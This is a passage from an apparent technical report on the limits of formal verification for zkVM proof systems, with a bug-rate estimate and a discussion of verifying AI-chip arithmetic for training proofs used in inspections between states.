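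The proof also covers only the parts that somebody has modelled. Dahlgren's team at Trail of Bits wrote its 95 proofs for Miden using a model of the executor, the part of the zkVM that runs programs. The proofs show what the core library does when the zkVM runs it correctly, but not that the constraints force a cheating prover to run it correctly. Miden could therefore be missing a constraint, as RISC Zero was, even though all 95 proofs are valid.

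StarkWare had a similar gap. It had verified some of its circuits before an edit elsewhere made the system unsound. Sun concludes that developers should extend formal verification to more of each system and use AI auditors to monitor the parts that are not yet verified.

The survey of 141 vulnerabilities gives a rough idea of how much this could achieve. Of the 124 that broke soundness, 94 were in circuits. Suppose a zkVM has a 50% chance of containing at least one soundness bug. If formal verification removed every circuit bug and nothing else, 30/124 of the expected number of bugs would remain, and the chance of at least one would fall to

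1 − 0.5^(30/124) = 15%.

That is a large improvement, though still far from certainty. The estimate is optimistic about the circuits, since some specifications will be wrong. It may also be too optimistic about a zkVM as a whole, because most of the surveyed circuits belonged to smaller applications, and a zkVM has more code outside its circuits that could contain bugs.

The verifier code is a good next target for formal verification because it is much smaller than the software that produces proofs. The proving software doesn't need verification, since the verifier assumes that the prover may use any software. Proving that every value affecting a check goes into the hash would rule out the mistake that OtterSec found in six systems. Cankaya likewise argues that formal verification is realistic only for very small trusted computing bases. One example is a prototype device, with a design of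 3,543 lines, that checks a processor's work before letting any output leave.

Some assumptions will remain no matter what engineers verify. A soundness theorem usually assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one and that certain problems are too hard to solve. The Ethereum Foundation's warning about BN254 concerned such an assumption, and no proof about the code could have prevented the problem. The compiler and the computer that runs the verifier code must also work correctly, although each state can at least choose its own computer.

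The circuit for an AI chip's multiplication and addition, which training proofs would use most, may be the hardest to verify. Like the tests discussed earlier, the theorem would need an exact description of the chip's arithmetic, which the manufacturer may not have published. The manufacturer may also be based in one of the states under inspection. The other states would then have to test the description against randomly chosen real chips before relying on the theorem.
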